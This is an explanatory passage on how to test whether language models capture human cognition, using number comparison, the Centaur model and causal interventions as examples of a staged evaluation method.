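Shah and colleagues' example is a reasoning test in which people complete a grid of shapes, which researchers have translated into grids of digits for language models. Number comparison shows more clearly why the stages matter. Researchers could measure how similar two numbers' embeddings are, how much probability the model gives to the right answer, how often it answers correctly when asked, or how much reasoning it writes first. These measures may disagree, so they recommend using more than one. At the third stage, finding that a model does worse on 8 and 9 than on 2 and 3 would not help researchers choose between the two number lines, since both predict it.

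The fourth stage is the most demanding. Shah and colleagues hold that a good match by a single model proves, at most, that such a model can produce the behaviour. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama, but this showed only that training on human choices improves predictions of human choices. Liu and Ding removed the instructions after Centaur had been trained with them. A more informative comparison would train one copy with the instructions and another without them, and see where their predictions differ.

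Even a careful comparison shows only what is necessary among the models compared. If language models lose the distance effect without some component, people might still produce it in another way. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend following up a good match with causal interventions, which researchers can carry out freely only on the model. To connect the results to people, researchers need untested predictions. For example, suppose disabling one component made a model worse at comparing close numbers but left the size effect unchanged. Neither number line predicts this, because both effects depend on the same ratio. If a distracting task then had the same effect on people, it would be evidence against a single number line in both people and the model, and the result could not have come from the model's training data.
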